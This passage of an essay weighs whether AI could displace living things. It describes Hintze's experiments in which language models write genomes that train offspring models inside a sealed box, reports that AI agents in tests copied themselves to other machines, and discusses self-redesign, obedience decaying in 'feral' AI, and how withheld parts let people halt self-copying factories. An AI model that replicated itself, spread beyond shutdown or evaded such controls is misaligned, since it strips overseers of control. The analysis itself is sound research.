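A language model can't normally read its own parameters, so it can't copy them the way Ray's ancestor copied its instructions. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) described a neural network that instead learns to reproduce the code that trains it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether language models that reproduce in a similar way can evolve.

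Hintze's method follows von Neumann's design, in which a machine uses one description both as instructions and as something to copy. The description here is a text called the genome, and the cycle runs as follows:

1. A model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out the genome.
2. A sealed software environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program. This program sets up a new, untrained model.
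3. The program trains the new model on the text of the genome until the model can recite it.
4. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The box supplies computing power and the software to run the genome, but it doesn't edit genomes or determine what an offspring will be. It blocks access to the network and to the parent's files, so a model can inherit only through the genome. Variation arises because language models pick each piece of text at random, weighted by learned probabilities, and so occasionally write a wrong character.

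Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the simplest ancestor, whose 1,791-byte genome trained a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. If errors occurred independently, this would be about one wrong byte in 5,400.

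None of the inexact copies could reproduce. Nearly all of the genome was working code, which is brittle in the way Ray described. In one offspring, a few wrong letters changed the name under which the program saved its model, so the box could not find the model.

If every mutation kills, no one can tell whether mutations pass to later generations. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model has to copy but the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the genome still worked. The mutation was heritable, since all 20 of this genome's offspring had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

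Other commercial models could write replicators too. Hintze described the box to nine leading models and gave each up to five attempts, reporting what had gone wrong after each failure. Five succeeded, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and models from Google and DeepSeek. Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra failed, and another model was unavailable. A content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although that model had already written the ancestor as Hintze's coding agent. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B also succeeded, out of seven mid-sized models that anyone can download. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

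### Selection, adaptation and drift

Hintze started with a deliberately poor replicator to see whether selection could improve it. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome kept settings such as learning speed on 48 separate lines, so a mutation could adjust the model slightly without breaking it. Each of 100 competing models received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation for training and producing offspring. Each offspring took one trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring.

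After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each joined two lines of settings, which disabled both lines and happened to make the model better at memorising its genome.

In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they trained their models. A mutant that barely trained its model was so fast that it took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Fitness therefore has to be measured by counting only offspring that can themselves reproduce.

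Replicators could also evolve a skill. One genome carried a 64-letter controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The training program deliberately varied these letters and left the rest of the genome alone. Hintze bred the replicators by choosing the offspring whose controllers scored best at each step, but the models did the copying and produced the variation. A perfect controller appeared at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip.

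Parts of the genome that were not under selection gradually decayed. One lineage began with 100 facts that did not affect reproduction. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the lines containing facts, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. Obedience in feral AI could decay the same way if nothing preserved it, even without the advantage that Boudry and Friederich's critics might expect disobedient variants to have.

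### Teaching a child with Qwen3-0.6B

These tiny models store little besides their own genomes. A useful language model has also been trained on a large body of text, about 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 family. That is too much text to fit in any genome a model could output, and the model doesn't store most of it word for word, so its offspring would have to be trained on text that the parent produced.

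Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million parameters and is one of the smallest models of its kind. It was too small to write a replicator, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. Its genome made the model generate a large body of text, then trained a blank model of the same design to match the first model's predictions.

Making a child trained on about two billion tokens took about two days on a rented H200 chip and cost $100 to $200, or took three days on a consumer graphics card. Most of the child's own offspring genomes worked, and many were exact, but the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. The trend suggested that even 100 billion tokens might raise that share to only about 41%, although the results were also consistent with steady improvement. If every generation kept a third of its parent's advantage,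 grandchildren would keep a ninth of the original. Hintze measured only the first generation but expects further losses, because models trained on other models' output tend to lose whatever is rare in it.

Training a child model on ten billion tokens would take one consumer card 10 to 16 days, so training a population of 100 would take about four and a half years. Hintze calls evolution by this method infeasible for now, which is true for an amateur, but a company with 100 cards could train the same population in about 16 days. Model size is a more serious obstacle. The smallest model that wrote a replicator has 45 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B and would need roughly 45 times as much computation per token, and its offspring would still contain less knowledge than their parents.

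### Copying a model without evolving

A model can also reproduce by copying the file that contains its parameters, and the copy retains everything the original learned. In tests from 2025 and 2026, including experiments that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited against Boudry, AI agents were able to copy themselves to other machines. Hintze's central point is that this kind of copying does not lead to evolution because it is exact. Retraining produces errors that selection can act on, but it takes much more computing than copying and loses knowledge.

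Exact copying still allows some selection. If several different models copied themselves, the one that copied fastest would become the most common. But once it had displaced the others, there would be no differences left to select between. A model that copied itself in a test would start a growing population only if its copies made further copies and found computers to run on faster than people shut them down.

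Hintze's distinction applies to a model's parameters, but an AI agent also has written instructions, memories and tools. These can change even if every copy of the model is identical. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, selection on instructions alone greatly changed the agents' accuracy. Agents that copied their model exactly but passed on altered instructions could therefore evolve, and each new copy would need only a file copy and a little text. The unchanged model would limit this evolution, since instructions can't give a model every ability it lacks.

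### Why mutation may fall to zero

Hintze also let the parameters themselves mutate. Each model output a program that copied the model's parameters with small random changes, along with a controller for the falling-block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers' scores started at 50% and on average reached only 57% to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove them.

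Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a small change turned most of the line that altered the parameters into a comment, which the computer ignored. The models then copied themselves exactly, so they reproduced more reliably than their rivals but could no longer improve at the game. Hintze then started 80 more populations in which any exact copy had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

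In Hintze's first lineage, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies and the rest could not reproduce. A rival that always copied itself exactly would leave about 1.4 times as many working offspring (60/43) each generation, and about 780 times as many descendants after 20 generations. A helpful mutation might eventually outweigh this advantage of perfect copying, but it would probably arrive too late.

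Organisms are also under pressure to copy accurately, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. They can't reach a mutation rate of zero, partly because more accurate copying takes time and energy. Once mutations are very rare, making them rarer also brings too little benefit for selection to favor it. A computer can copy a file perfectly and check the result using almost no time or energy.

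In Kenneth Harris's model of self-designing AI, programs that only copy themselves help by preserving the best designs. Hintze's populations, however, stopped changing while their controllers were still poor. Preserving a design is useful only if other programs keep producing new ones.

### Redesign instead of random mutation

Software can combine exact copying with variation. Random mutation is a disadvantage because most changes do harm, but a system that redesigned its successors could test each change and fall back on an exact copy if the change failed. Similarly, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit copies of their own code while older versions stay in an archive.

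Suppose a lineage spends 5% of its resources on redesign. A quarter of its offspring reproduce 30% faster than their parents, and the rest are exact copies. After one generation, this lineage will be 5% smaller than one that never changes, and after two it will be 3% smaller. After three it will be about 8% larger, because its members inherit earlier improvements and add new ones. Selection would then favour continued change as long as there were improvements left to find.

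Hintze suggests copying a language model's parameters exactly and then training the copy further on a set of texts. Each offspring would inherit the parameters and an altered version of the texts. This would keep the parent's knowledge and require only a short training run. Other researchers have built parts of such a system, but Hintze knows of no system that combines them and did not test the idea. Hintze would call it Lamarckian self-modification instead of Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what their parents had learned. The name matters little for the question of replacement, because Lewontin's conditions don't require random variation.

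Redesign removes the obstacle only if the tests measure the right thing. A system that judged its successors by speed could repeat the mistake that wiped out Hintze's population, and some faults might take several generations to appear. A capable system might also refuse to redesign itself, because an altered copy might not keep its aims. Hintze's paper ends by asking AI models not to make themselves evolve, and warns that after enough generations a descendant "would no longer be you". If only some systems took this advice, those that kept changing would have a better chance of outgrowing the rest.

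## Can machines build machines without human industry?

Software that redesigned its own successors would still need hardware. Chips, cooling fans and power stations all fail. If 5% of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years, but only 8% after fifty. Even while its hardware lasted, a program could take over much human work without taking any soil, water or sunlight from other organisms. To displace organisms, AI systems would need an industry that could gather materials and energy and build more of itself. People still do the parts of that work that machines can't, much as bees pollinate the clover in Butler's analogy.

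### Four kinds of closure

A self-copying system would have full, or 100%, closure if it met four requirements:

- **Parts:** it makes every component it contains, and every tool needed to make those components.
- **Materials:** it finds and refines all its raw materials in its surroundings.
- **Energy:** it captures enough power, in a usable form, to run itself and build copies.
- **Information:** it directs all the work without outside designers or operators.

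Even a factory with full closure would take in ore and sunlight from outside. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who tried to build a self-reproducing workshop, used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a system needs from outside. According to Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments*, Zuse thought a machine's independence depended on how complex a frame it needed. He suspected the most practical designs would leave the control system in the frame.

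Closure requires machines to make every part they use, including the parts of the tools that make other parts. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) points out that the list of parts is finite if each part adds, on average, less than one new part to it. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires, on average, 0.8 others that aren't yet on the list. The first 1,000 add 800, which add 640, and so on, up to a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000. If each kind required one or more, the list would never end. Human industry makes all of its own machines, so a finite list must exist, but people do some of the work. The report leaves open how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

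### Why a missing 1% matters

Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 99 tons of a copy of itself in a year, but people must supply the last ton, which consists of chips and precision bearings. As long as they supply a ton for every copy, the number of factories doubles each year. If they can deliver only ten tons a year, one factory still becomes 16 after four years, but then only ten more can be completed each year. After ten years there are 76 factories instead of 1,024.

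If the imported parts wear out after ten years, the same deliveries can never maintain more than 100 factories. If the suppliers' output grows by 3% a year, the number of factories will eventually grow by 3% a year too, however fast the factories could make everything else. Organisms face similar limits. Large areas of the ocean have plenty of light and nitrogen but few algae, because the water contains too little iron.

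A factory with 99% closure can add 100 tons to itself for each ton it imports, which makes it very useful to its owner. But it is still far from independent, because whoever makes the last 1% can stop its growth.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, the NASA team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed". Mining robots would dig up soil, and a chemical plant would extract metals and other materials from it. Other machines would cast and cut parts, assembly robots would fit them together, and a canopy of solar cells would supply power. After a year of unpacking, the seed would cover a disc 120 metres across. It would then make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough to copy itself once.

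Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the same design, wrote that 100 tons and one year were trial values. They chose the mass partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and called the figures for individual components "only crude estimates". In NASA's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stand idle during the Moon's two-week nights. After 20 calendar years, there would be 512 factories if each built its own copy, or about 12,000 if they all worked together on each new factory so that it could start work sooner.

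The report mentions closure of 90–96%, but that figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. For the self-copying design, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For any one chemical element, the answer is

R = (element's share of the factory) / (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

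An element that makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil requires about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory if the plant recovers 93% of it. The element that requires the most soil determines how much the factory needs for full closure. The lunar design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have needed almost 3,000. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less gave more than 90% closure, so the team suggested that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper. Engineers call such imports "vitamins".

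This calculation covers only the chemical elements. A factory could have every element in a chip and still be unable to make the chip. NASA never built the lunar factory, which would have needed people to design it, make the seed, launch it and perhaps supervise it from Earth.

### What people supplied in later experiments

The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, prints plastic parts for another RepRap. People supply the plastic, electricity, metal rods, motors and electronics, and assemble the copy. Bowyer compared this to the relationship between insects and flowers, because people help the printer reproduce and get printed goods in return, as insects pollinate flowers and get nectar. Users have altered the design and shared the versions that worked, so it has evolved through artificial selection.

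In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, the engineer Alex Ellery argued that the next step was to print a motor, because motors drive lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and robot arms. Ellery wanted a design that a factory on the Moon could make from local materials. A first version used wires that contract when heated, but its printed plastic parts were so rough that friction stopped it from working well. A metal version worked, but made only about one turn a second because the wires had to cool between pulls.

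A more conventional electric motor ran much better, but its core had alternating layers of steel and plastic, which are hard to print together. Ellery had the steel layers printed on a commercial laser machine, and the motor still needed separate coils of wire and a complicated assembly. People therefore supplied the printers, the refined materials and much of the work. Ellery concluded that self-replicating machines were within reach, but acknowledged in *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon* (2018) that nobody had yet built a machine that could copy itself as organisms do.

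*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that grow by taking in parts. Each part is a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end. Six bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66% faster down a slope. In another test, a robot shed a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it found nearby.

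The robots grew without help from any other kind of machine, but people made the bars, charged the batteries and steered with a keyboard. They also adjusted the ground over 37 attempts until the tetrahedron could form. When Wyder and colleagues gave simulated bars random commands instead, none of 2,000 runs produced a tetrahedron.

Von Neumann warned that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete duplicate. Assembling a machine from bars that each have their own motors, battery and circuit board is much closer to inserting that fuse than to building a machine from lunar soil.

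### How much of the chip industry would machines need?

None of these machines made its own electronics. NASA's mass estimates for the seed include about three tons for making electronics. A chip factory cost about $10 billion and used around 30 physical and chemical processes, and Ellery thought it was "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. Ellery therefore ruled out modern computers and considered relays and vacuum tubes, which are much easier to make.

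Using vacuum tubes instead of chips would greatly limit the machines' intelligence. The H200 chip that Hintze rented to train a child model has about 80 billion transistors. The same number of vacuum tubes, at ten grams each, would weigh 800,000 tons. Machines could therefore make simple controllers long before they could make hardware able to run today's AI.

To make chips like the H200, machines would need nearly the whole existing supply chain. It includes refineries for extremely pure silicon, suppliers of special gases and light-sensitive chemicals, factories that carry out more than a thousand steps, and plants that package and test the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each of these has about 100,000 parts and weighs about 180 tons, nearly twice as much as NASA's seed.

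Older kinds of chip need far less. In 2021 Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, using second-hand equipment. The simplest chip industry whose products could run the whole machine economy is somewhere between that garage and today's industry, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

Machines could postpone the problem by stockpiling chips, which are light and can last for years. But exponential growth soon exhausts any stockpile. If a population doubled every year, enough chips for a thousand times as many machines would run out in about ten years.

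### What robots can do in factories

AI systems could reach closure by taking over the work people do in existing mines and factories, so they would not need to start from a seed like NASA's.

Machines already do much of the work of building machines. *Toward deep automation* says that simple, specialised machines perform most of the movements in a factory, and that humanoid robots are a way to fill the remaining jobs in buildings designed for people. The International Federation of Robotics expected companies to install 619,000 robots in 2026, according to an article in The Economist quoted in Naked Capitalism's *The Economist wrecks its limited credibility in article on dark factories* (2026). Robots have helped make other robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would build robots under the supervision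 of about 100 people.

The remaining jobs are harder to automate. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that effectively no Optimus humanoid robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Robohorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026). Unitree, a Chinese humanoid manufacturer, got 73.6% of its revenue from research and education. Cost matters as well as ability. The American supermarket chain Kroger decided to close three of its eight robotic warehouses while expanding its use of gig workers, according to The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026).

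These reports date from the first half of 2026, and robots have been improving quickly. In August, Binder (2026) wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models were controlling robot arms and drones. Binder argues that the obstacle has been control rather than hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well.

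By late 2026, robots could do a growing range of factory tasks, but no group of them ran a complete supply chain from mine to finished robot. For example, people still operated many of the machine tools that made parts for data centres. Saville (2026), whose company sells software to automate such tools, warns that operators are becoming scarce.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined how fast industry could grow if it no longer needed people. Its 2025 essay *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers. Robots would then replace them, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, tiny machines that build with atomic precision, like those Drexler proposed, might copy themselves in weeks or days. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for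 doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set.

Binder estimated how fast the robot stage could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced human labour in these tables with robots and chips, then used a method devised by von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. At that rate, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the result.

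Growth is so fast mainly because the economy can reinvest nearly everything it makes. Suppose machines produce 80% of their own value each year, after the cost of materials, and 10% of them wear out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock of machines grows by 70% a year and doubles in 1.3 years. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as Binder says they do now, the stock grows by only 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. Today there is little point in building factories faster than people can staff them.

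The estimate assumes AI that can do any work a person can do remotely, and Binder thought existing systems were not yet close to that. Even with such AI, the change would start slowly because few suitable robots exist. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. Governments could forbid the robots, but Binder doubts that every government would, because a country that allowed them would become much richer than its rivals.

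Another objection is that some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could help with it. Production could then grow 20-fold before labour ran short, by which time AI would probably have learned the rest. This is a good answer for tasks that most people can learn, but a weaker one for tasks like making the mirrors in a chip-printing machine, which only a few specialists can do. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth would also take little more than four years, so AI would have only that long to learn the remaining tasks before labour ran short.

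Energy also limits how fast such an industry could grow. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If all the power from solar panels went into making new ones, their number would double in about eight months. If half of it went to robots, mines and other uses, doubling would take about 17 months. Binder's own estimate of the doubling time for an economy that gave up fossil fuels is closer to two years than one. To double every week, an industry would need an energy source that generated as much energy as its manufacture used in about ten days.

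### Doubling times compared

An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 20 times as fast as today's, but far more slowly than many organisms can multiply.

| System | Doubling time | What it needs ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria in rich broth | About 20 minutes | Sugar, amino acids and vitamins |
| *E. coli* on sugar and minerals | About an hour | Sugar |
| Fruit flies | 1–3 days | Yeast and rotting fruit |
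| Annual plant with 50 surviving offspring | About 65 days, averaged over the year | Only simple substances such as water and minerals |
| World economy growing 3% a year | About 23 years | Food and oxygen from other organisms |
| NASA's lunar factory | One working year, or two calendar years | The first seed, and perhaps some imported parts |
| Binder's automated economy | One to two years | AI that can replace human workers |
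| Final stage of *The industrial explosion* | Days or weeks | Machines that nobody has yet built |

Some of the fastest-reproducing organisms have poor closure. *E. coli* takes about three times as long to divide when it has to make its own amino acids, and fruit flies depend on other organisms for most of their nutrients. The estimate for fruit flies comes from a reader's comment on *The industrial explosion*, which suggested growing robots from fast-breeding biological material so they wouldn't need worldwide supply chains. If that material contained DNA, the robots would be a new form of DNA-based life rather than a replacement for it.

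A shorter doubling time does not guarantee that one replicator will displace another. The descendants of a single bacterium, doubling every 20 minutes, would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but bacteria have not displaced elephants, which take at least ten years to double. Bacteria run out of food and then die about as fast as they divide. An annual plant may scatter thousands of seeds, but in a stable population only one of them, on average, survives to reproduce. Competition between machines and organisms would likewise depend on the growth rates each achieves, after all losses, in the places where they meet.

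Slow growers can also outcompete fast ones once space runs out. Weeds usually cover an abandoned field first, but trees eventually shade them out.

Even without competitors, machines could not keep doubling at a constant rate on a planet's surface. NASA's team noted that a factory surrounded by others has no room to expand, so growth eventually happens only at the edge unless transport links can get around this. If the edge of a circular industrial zone advances by a kilometre a year, a zone with a radius of one kilometre doubles its area in five months, while one with a radius of 100 kilometres takes 41 years. NASA also calculated that about three billion seeds would cover the Moon, a number that a single seed would reach in fewer than 32 doublings.

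### Machines built to manufacture and machines built to evolve

In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin distinguish "maker-replicators", which engineers design to manufacture things, from "evo-replicators", which researchers design to evolve. NASA's factory is a maker-replicator, while Tierra's programs are evo-replicators. Von Neumann wanted a machine that could both manufacture things and evolve. Maker-replicators are usually complicated from the start because they must produce many kinds of parts. Researchers can start an evo-replicator with a few simple parts and hope that evolution will add complexity.

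Engineers try to prevent mutation in maker-replicators because selection could favour mutants that no longer serve their owners. Suppose each factory spends half its effort on goods for its owner and half on copying itself, so that the number of factories doubles every two years. A mutant that only copied itself could double its numbers every year. After 20 years, it would have about a million descendants, compared with about a thousand for an ordinary factory.

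Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments* describes several precautions. In 2000 the Foresight Institute recommended against designs that could withstand mutation or evolve. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle proposed that people keep control of self-replicating machines' instructions or raw materials, and wanted the law to prohibit any such machine that was not inherently safe. Designers can therefore leave closure incomplete as a safety measure, so that people can stop growth by withholding the last 1% of parts.

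Engineers could also detect mutations before a new factory starts work. NASA estimated that a full description of its seed would take about 272 billion bits. If the copying process got one bit wrong in every million billion, about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error. A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole description, would catch almost all of these errors. Engineers could also encrypt the description so that a single wrong bit scrambled the result.

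A machine in an unpredictable place needs to adapt. NASA's team thought any machine able to reproduce in such surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself to some extent. Taylor and Dorin doubt that a human designer could foresee every situation, and think learning or evolution would make the task easier. They still expect maker-replicators to come first, because they think large machines that evolve would be expensive, dangerous and of little short-term benefit.

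Factories that copy their instructions perfectly could still take part in evolution. NASA expected operators on Earth to send the lunar factories improved designs by remote control. If different AI systems competed to supply these designs instead, selection would act on the software, and each improvement could reach existing factories before those factories reproduced. Checksums would not prevent this, but people could still stop the growth if they controlled a part that the factories could not make.

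## Which uses less energy to think and to capture sunlight?

A self-copying factory that uses most of its power for thinking has little left for building copies. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a large AI data centre needs hundreds of megawatts, but the data centre serves millions of people. It can also run on solar panels, which capture far more sunlight than plants do. Whether carbon-based life has the advantage depends on how much thinking each system can do per watt and how many watts it can get from a square metre of sunlight.

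### The least heat a computation can produce

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat Q released at temperature T raises it by Q/T. Q/T must therefore be at least k ln 2, which gives

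Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, is the same for cells and chips at the same temperature. It is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 31 kelvin could in principle erase bits with a tenth of the heat needed at body temperature (about 310 kelvin), whereas cells stop working when their water freezes. On Earth, however, a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved, so only machines in places that are already cold would benefit.

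Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, calculated how close cells come to the limit when they make proteins. Each time a ribosome adds an amino acid to a chain, it selects one of 20 kinds, so the step needs at least kT ln 20, or about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, which supply about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, only about 26 times the minimum. Copying one letter of DNA takes 12 molecules of ATP, about 165 times the minimum for that step. The calculation leaves out the work of gathering loose amino acids into a chain, so ribosomes are probably even more efficient than these figures.

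The efficiency of ribosomes at making proteins is not evidence that brains think efficiently. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, use between 100,000 and 100 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

### How much computing would match a brain?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many arithmetic operations a second would let a computer perform every cognitive task that a human brain can. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, sets out the main method, which counts the signals that arrive at synapses:

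operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 signal a second. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these ranges gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, with less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

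The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. Neuroscientists can't record all the signals that enter a neuron in a living animal, so they can't tell how simple a calculation would reproduce its output. They have had a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Estimates for the retina, one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, also vary widely. Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated 10⁹ calculations a second. Estimates based on artificial neural networks that predict the retina's signals are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.

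Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough, not how much the brain does, so a better program might need far less.

The chipmaker NVIDIA's Rubin chips entered full production in 2026. According to the company, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of them can perform a peak of 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ on more precise 16-bit numbers. That is 7 trillion 8-bit operations or 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each watt.

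| Operations per second to match a brain | Power with 8-bit arithmetic | Power with 16-bit arithmetic | Compared with a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low) | 1.4 watts | 6 watts | 3 to 14 times less |
| 10¹⁵ (middle) | 140 watts | 630 watts | 7 to 31 times more |
| 10¹⁷ (high) | 14 kilowatts | 63 kilowatts | 700 to 3,100 times more |

The brain and chips would be equally energy-efficient if the brain performed between 3 × 10¹³ and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is near the low end of Carlsmith's range. The brain therefore probably uses less power for the same work, but the uncertainty about its speed is much larger than its advantage over chips at the middle estimate. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

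Memory makes the comparison worse for a single artificial mind. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 350 chips, drawing roughly 870 kilowatts. Those chips could perform enough operations for about 6,000 minds at the middle estimate, or 140 watts each, but only if the minds were copies that shared one set of stored connections. Cannell found the same pattern in *Brain Efficiency*, where about 1,000 chips from 2021 could hold one brain-sized network and run about 1,000 copies of it. In a comment, Cannell put the power at about a kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times as much as a brain uses but only ten times as much as a whole human body.

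### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already within a factor of about ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its size. If so, better chips might match the brain's efficiency but could never greatly surpass it. His argument starts from the Landauer limit, which applies only when a computer erases a bit very slowly or very unreliably. Cannell estimates that a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 50 times the limit.

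Most of a brain's volume is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use this minimum energy to pass a bit along, so the brain's wiring needs about a watt. Cannell also treats each synapse as multiplying two quantities by letting charged particles through. To match the precision of 8-bit arithmetic, a synapse would need about 100,000 particles per signal, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, half the usual figure, which leaves little room for improvement.

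Nerve signals are about a million times slower than those in a computer, but Cannell thinks this slowness is also efficient. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so a machine like the brain but a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and as much cooling for its size as a graphics chip.

One reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts that representing a bit reliably takes more energy, but points out that a computer could recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. It also argues that synapses need not be the standard for how much energy multiplication takes. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue method. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using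 any.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a test case that arose from the objection about wires. One participant in a contest to check Cannell's claims considered 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable carrying one watt of signal power. About 0.9 watts would turn into heat, and the rest could in theory deliver 160 billion bits a second. This works out at roughly 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules. Such a cable is far too thick to fit inside a chip or a skull, but it shows that the bound is not a law of physics. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

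Cannell answered that the claim was only about conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit they erase, and agreed to say so more clearly. Computers that recover this energy might never be practical at room temperature, and few people are working on them. With this restriction, the argument is a forecast about engineering that could turn out to be right, but it can't rule out better hardware, especially if AI systems design it.

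Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubt that brains are near the ultimate limit. David Wolpert, who worked with Kempes on the efficiency of cells, notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), cites cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

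Other critics think efficiency matters little. A comment in *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considers a computer that matches a human brain but draws 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than most workers earn in rich countries. Another commenter compared brains to birds, which fly further per calorie than aircraft but can't cross the Atlantic in an afternoon. This is a good argument about which workers a company would choose, but a weaker one about evolution, because a population that had to gather its own energy would grow more slowly if each member needed 20 kilowatts.

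### Energy per answer

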